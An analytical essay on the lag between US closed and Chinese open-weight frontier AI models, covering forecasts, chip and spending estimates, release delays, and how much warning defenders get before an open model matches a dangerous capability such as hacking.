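Whether another forecast came true depends on the definition of overtaking. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, predicted, "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this a hit because Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, published before the grading, had said that "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar"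 and required the lead to cover broad ability and survive routine updates of the ranking. The hit is defensible on the original wording, but the forecast was a miss by the stricter standard.

### Current bets

*AI 2027* forecasts that China will remain three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* bases this forecast mainly on chips. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. This fivefold advantage doesn't produce a longer lag because the American chips are split among many companies. If China put 10% of the world's computing into one project and the largest American project had 15 to 20%, the American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing.

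China's supply of engineers makes little difference in this argument, because research methods leak between companies and testing new ideas requires chips. In the project's model of a future with automated research, even a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times faster. The project's longer-range forecast depends on enforcement. A slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 under the present weak controls, while a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond under strict ones.

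In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects the American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead, even though he thinks the recent open models are very good. One reason is that he expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026. He thinks the effect on their models would show three to nine months later.

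The other reason is access to users. Reinforcement learning increasingly needs tasks that resemble real work, and people bring such work to products like Claude Code and Codex. A company that runs such a product could train its models directly on users' feedback, while a developer that publishes weights for others to run sees much less of it. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed laboratories can dominate. He still expects open models to keep pace on established benchmarks and to win more of the market for repetitive automated tasks.

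It is too early to judge these predictions. The lag at release on the Progress Index fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, so closed models hadn't begun to widen their lead by that measure. But if funding ran out at the end of 2026, the first effects would be visible between about March and September 2027, based on Lambert's estimate of the delay.

### Chips and money

According to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead when the United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Chinese developers matched GPT-4 in 14 months. The controls do seem to have widened the gap in computing power, as Amodei had expected. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's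 AI computing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before.

That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million and China's 5% was about 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8%, compared with the 12% guessed in *AI 2027*.

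ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates. One analyst counted chips, including rented ones, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. Even these totals are only about 1.6 times the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* attributes to OpenAI alone in 2025.

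The gap in spending is just as wide. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each.

If ability depended only on chips, Chinese models would be further behind than they are. Suppose a follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power, and both multiply theirs by four each year, as OpenAI has recently done. The follower will have as much as the leader has today after

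log 5 / log 4 ≈ 1.16 years

or 14 months. Since mid-2024 the measured lags have mostly been between two and eight months. Followers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as by copying published methods and skipping experiments that failed elsewhere. Lambert calls it surprising that the closed models' margin hadn't grown in line with their advantage in computing.

Tighter controls should therefore lengthen the gap and looser ones should shorten it, but it is hard to tell from the past few years by how much. Two changes could make chips matter more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which increases their advantage over everyone else. Nvidia, meanwhile, was preparing in April 2026 to sell its more advanced H200 chip to China, which could shorten the gap. Huawei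 had by then overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

### Access to the best models

Limits on distillation should also lengthen the gap, at least for a while. Lambert bets that they won't determine the balance between open and closed models, which is consistent with how much Chinese developers now rely on their own reinforcement learning. American companies could probably limit distillation more by offering their best models only to selected customers than by catching fake accounts.

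Keeping a model back also changes the measured lag. Ignoring differences in how the two sides test their models,

gap between laboratories = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training. For Claude Mythos, the delay was 114 days by SemiAnalysis' tentative estimate.

The fall in the leaders' delay from 218 days to 114 should have lengthened the public lag by almost three and a half months if followers' own delays hadn't changed, but the public lag has become much shorter since GPT-4. If the two delays are typical, followers have sped up by more than the public dates suggest. However, two models are very weak evidence, and one of the figures is based on a guess. Longer safety testing by the leaders would shrink the public gap without making any follower more capable.

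A company can use an unreleased model to help with its own research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's internal model speeds up work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, and algorithms account for about half of all progress. Total progress would then be 1.25 times as fast, giving the leader an extra three months of progress each year. A follower can use published models for its own research, so the leader's advantage depends on how much better its private models are than the published ones.

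The evidence for a large effect was weak at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. The project thinks this speeds up AI research as a whole by much less than a factor of two, because researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Both results come from models that are now old, so the advantage is probably larger today.

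Theft of model weights would suddenly move the gap in the other direction. The State of AI Report forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model before the report grades its forecasts in 2027. Of the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018, 48% came true.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had published the weights of its Max models for only one generation. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba still plans to publish the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models.

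A closed model has little effect on the gap while a stronger open model exists. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks for which the company published results, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the rest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, while the open K3.1 scored 67.2.

The effect would be much larger if Moonshot did the same. If it had never published K3.1 Pro's weights, the best open model on 3 December could have been Ergo, and open models could have lagged by as much as 177 days instead of 93. Lambert thinks the supply of open models depends entirely on whether companies can make money while giving weights away, so a funding shortage could lead more companies to withhold their flagship models' weights, as well as make those models weaker.

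### The same lag at a faster pace

A lag in months doesn't show how much the frontier improves in that time. On the Progress Index, the frontier rose from about 323 with Fable 5 on 9 June to 368 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or roughly 9 points a month. At that pace, a 93-day lag equals about 27 points.

Index points are hard to interpret, but the length of a task is easier to picture. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model becomes unreliable at it. If this length doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

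2^(L / D)

With a constant lag of four months, the factor depends only on how fast the frontier moves:

| Doubling time | Advantage in task length | If the follower manages 10 hours, the leader manages |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 12.6 hours |
| 6 months | 1.59 times | 15.9 hours |
| 3 months | 2.52 times | 25.2 hours |

In the first case, a customer might not notice the difference. In the last, if a working day is about seven hours, the leader can finish jobs more than two working days longer than the follower's limit.

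Faster progress can also shorten the lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability. A follower that stays 8 ECI points behind is almost seven months behind when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and about three and a half months behind when it gains 28.

### A few months' notice

If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can block certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. None of this works once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anyone can copy the weights, run them without the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing. The lag is therefore the time that governments and people who defend computer systems have to prepare.

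Claude Mythos gives a rough measure of that time for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in British government tests. If those tests are a fair comparison, defenders had at most seven months from the announcement, and less than five from Mythos 5's release in June. Anthropic gave them a longer warning by announcing the ability before releasing the model widely. But if Anthropic finished training in mid-February, it knew of the ability roughly seven weeks before anyone else.

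Seven months is short for large organisations. Suppose a hospital network needs 90 days to install the fix for a software flaw on all its machines. If the lag is 211 days, the software's makers have 121 days to find the flaw and write the fix. If the lag is 64 days, as it was between Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, the hospitals would still be installing the fix when the open model came out, even if it had been ready on the first day. Governments would do better to plan for the shorter lag, because nobody knows in advance how long the lag will be for a new ability.

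JPMorganChase expects China to develop technology comparable to Mythos and warns that this could expose finance, energy, telecommunications and health systems to attacks by states and others. Chow reports that officials in Washington were debating in July how tightly to control access to American frontier models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Restricting access to frontier models can give defenders a head start and make distillation harder. Banning open models would probably do less. Lambert argues that another country would train and publish a model above any American limit, since training a near-frontier model costs little compared with running AI at scale.

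Developers can also try to remove the dangerous ability before they publish a model. Alibaba says it trained Qwen4-Max on data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to strengthen attacks. Defensive and offensive skills are hard to separate, because an attacker also has to find a flaw first. Moonshot also reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before release, but the model still matched Mythos 5.
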